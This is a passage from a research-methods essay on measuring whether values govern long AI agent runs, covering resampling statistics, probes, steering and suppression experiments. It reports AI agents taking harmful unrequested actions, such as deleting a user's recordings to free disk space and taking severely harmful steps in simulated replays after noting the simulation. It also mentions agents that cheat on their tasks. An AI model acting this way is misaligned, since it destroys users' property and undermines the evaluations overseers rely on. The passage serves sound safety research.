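Resamples from one transcript all share the text up to the point where the researcher cut it. They can show precisely what the agent does after that text, but they are weak evidence of what it does in general, because another transcript might lead to different behaviour.

When Anthropic replayed the incidents with newer models, it took a decision point from each of three transcripts and checked how often a model declined to take the harmful next step. Claude Opus 5 declined every time in the Mythos 5 transcript, almost never in the research model's transcript, and about half the time in the Claude Opus 4.7 transcript. An estimate based on only one of these transcripts would have been precise but misleading.

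Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between samples from the same group. If a researcher takes m resamples from each of k transcripts, they are worth about

km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent runs for estimating the agent's average rate. The table uses an invented ρ of 0.2.

| Transcripts | Resamples from each | Total | Worth in independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
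| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |

Even a million resamples from a single transcript would give no more information than five independent runs, and the researcher could not estimate ρ from them. The sample sizes of 430 and 4,700 therefore apply only to a question about one fixed transcript or to runs that are independent from the start. Comparing two conditions within the same transcripts needs fewer samples because differences in the transcripts' baseline rates cancel out, but the intervention may still have a much larger effect in some transcripts than in others.

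Probes raise the same problem. Steps from the same run share a task, a website and much of their text, so a probe can seem to predict new steps when it has only learned features of that run. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026), which monitors and steers agents that cheat on their tasks, therefore keeps all steps from a run together in either the training or the test data. Aghzal and colleagues did the same.

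### Cheaper tests and what they leave out

Cutting the transcript shortly before a decision and resampling from there saves the most compute. Suppose the disk agent reaches a folder of recordings with a nearly full disk in 2% of runs and deletes them half the time, so 1% of runs end in a deletion. If strengthening its regard for the files lowers the deletion rate at that point from 50% to 25%, the overall rate falls to 0.5%. Detecting this change takes about 4,700 full runs per condition. Resampling from the moment the agent finds the folder takes only about 55 per condition, because it compares 50% with 25% instead of 1% with 0.5%.

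The researcher cannot see whether the value affects how often the agent gets into that situation. A careful agent, for example, might have moved old log files first and never run short of space. The resamples also start with everything the agent had already done. Anthropic warns that misbehaviour in its replays may partly continue harmful behaviour from earlier in the transcript.

Screening reduces the number of places to test. Attribution can miss a strongly active representation, and its backward pass has to keep or recompute activations for the whole text. Probes need even less computation. Goodfire recommends them partly because transcripts can run to millions of tokens, and having a second model judge them all is slow and expensive.

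However, a probe may stop working when the run changes. Aghzal and colleagues predicted from the last token of the prompt whether their web agent was about to invent a page element, with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along a direction from a probe at a slightly later position fixed 85% of these errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. When they listed the available actions in another format, steering along the same direction fixed only 58% of the errors. A long run may well contain such changes, for example when a summary replaces the original text.

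The results of a screen also don't show what it missed. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the ones that contained a fourth incident. A later search covered 481 million, filtering first for simple signs such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the filter flagged. A researcher who screens a run for steps where a value seems active should also test a random sample of the other steps to estimate how many the screen missed.

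Reusing a cached prefix saves computation without leaving anything out, as long as the intervention comes late. When a model processes a text, it can store the intermediate results that later tokens need and reuse them in every continuation. If a researcher cuts a million-token run at token 990,000 and steers only from there on, the model processes the first 990,000 tokens once for all the resamples. But an intervention at token 200,000 changes the results that later tokens depend on, so the model has to recompute the remaining 800,000 tokens for every vector and every strength. Keeping the old cache for those tokens would mix steered and unsteered states in a way that would not occur in a fully steered or an unsteered run. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, avoided this by recomputing the whole cache at every turn.

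The cheapest option is to replace the long run with a short replica. Yap's steering study cost about $250 in rented computing time, most of it for training the SAEs. All 1,800 rollouts took 12 hours on a single processor. But each rollout lasted at most five turns, so the whole study contains at most 9,000 turns, fewer than there would be in five runs as long as the Mythos 5 incident. With 50 tasks per condition, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

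Results from short tests may not carry over to long agent runs. Pinto compared steering in ordinary chats with steering in an agent harness with dummy tools, using eight combinations of model and steering goal. In the harness, Gemma 3 12B reached half of the full effect at 62% of the dose it needed in chat, while Llama 3.1 8B needed 21% more than in chat. A vector can therefore look stronger in the agent than in chat at one dose and weaker at another. The right dose might also drift over a long run, but Pinto did not compare early turns with late ones.

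A replica can also create the belief it is supposed to test. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In each of those runs, the model had first written, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The program that ran the simulation was also trying to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the rates.

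### Values that act once and values that govern a run

Most of the tests in earlier sections check whether a value affects one step. A company that leaves an agent alone for a day needs to know whether the value governs the whole run, which it could do in two ways. The value might shape an early plan, such as moving every old recording to an archive, which the agent then follows without representing anyone's claim to the files. Or the agent might represent that claim again at each decision and hold back each time because of that representation.

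The first agent could fail if something disrupts its plan or a summary omits the plan, while the second could fail whenever it doesn't recognise that the files belong to someone. A researcher can tell the two agents apart by briefly suppressing the representation and tracking how long the effect lasts.

Brief interventions can have lasting effects. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four models starting at the last token of the prompt and stopped after a short span or even a single token. Across five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. It could even change the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. This fits with Yap's finding that steering fails when it starts only after the model has read the prompt. But these experiments tested single answers, and the effect may not last through hundreds of tool calls. In Mythos 5, a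 reminder about scope lost more than half of its effect within three turns.

An effect can outlast the intervention because later tokens still attend to the altered activations, or because the model wrote something different while the vector was applied. If the model reprocesses the new text from the start without the vector, any remaining effect must come through the text or through changes to files and other parts of the agent's environment. These are also the only ways an effect can persist after a compaction that discards all earlier messages.

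For the disk agent, a researcher could pick five widely spaced points in a run and start several branches from each. Some branches continue normally. In others, the researcher suppresses the agent's regard for the user's files, either for one step or from then on. After a fixed delay, the researcher plants the same decision in every branch, for instance by filling the disk and adding a folder of old recordings that belong to the user. The planted decision is needed because the branches soon diverge, so counting deletions at step 500 in each would compare different situations. Each branch gets only one planted decision, since the first could influence how the agent handles a second.

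The invented figures below show the percentage-point rise in unrequested deletions compared with branches that continued normally. The suppression begins early in the run.

| Role of the value | Right after one-step suppression | 100 steps after one-step suppression | 100 steps into lasting suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters only at the early step | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapes an early plan | 30 | 25 | 25 |
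| Acts again at each decision | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The first and third agents look the same if the researcher suppresses the value for only one step. The researcher can tell them apart by keeping the value suppressed and checking whether this still affects a later decision. Starting the suppression at later points helps to identify the second agent, because suppressing the value should have little effect once that agent has made its plan.

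Lasting suppression is the riskiest part of the experiment, since adding a vector for thousands of steps could damage the agent in ways that adding it for a single step would not. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* describes a gentler option, which adds the vector only when a score passes a threshold. The random-vector control has to run for just as long.

The experiment takes 1,125 branches and about 42,000 steps, with planted decisions after 1, 10 and 100 steps and 25 branches for each combination. That is roughly 22 runs as long as the Mythos 5 incident. Twenty-five branches are enough to detect a rise from 4% to 34%, but detecting a rise from 4% to 9%, which is what a fading effect might look like, takes about 380. These figures cover a single transcript. Repeating the experiment on 20 transcripts would take about as many steps as 440 such runs, even with only 25 branches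 for each combination.
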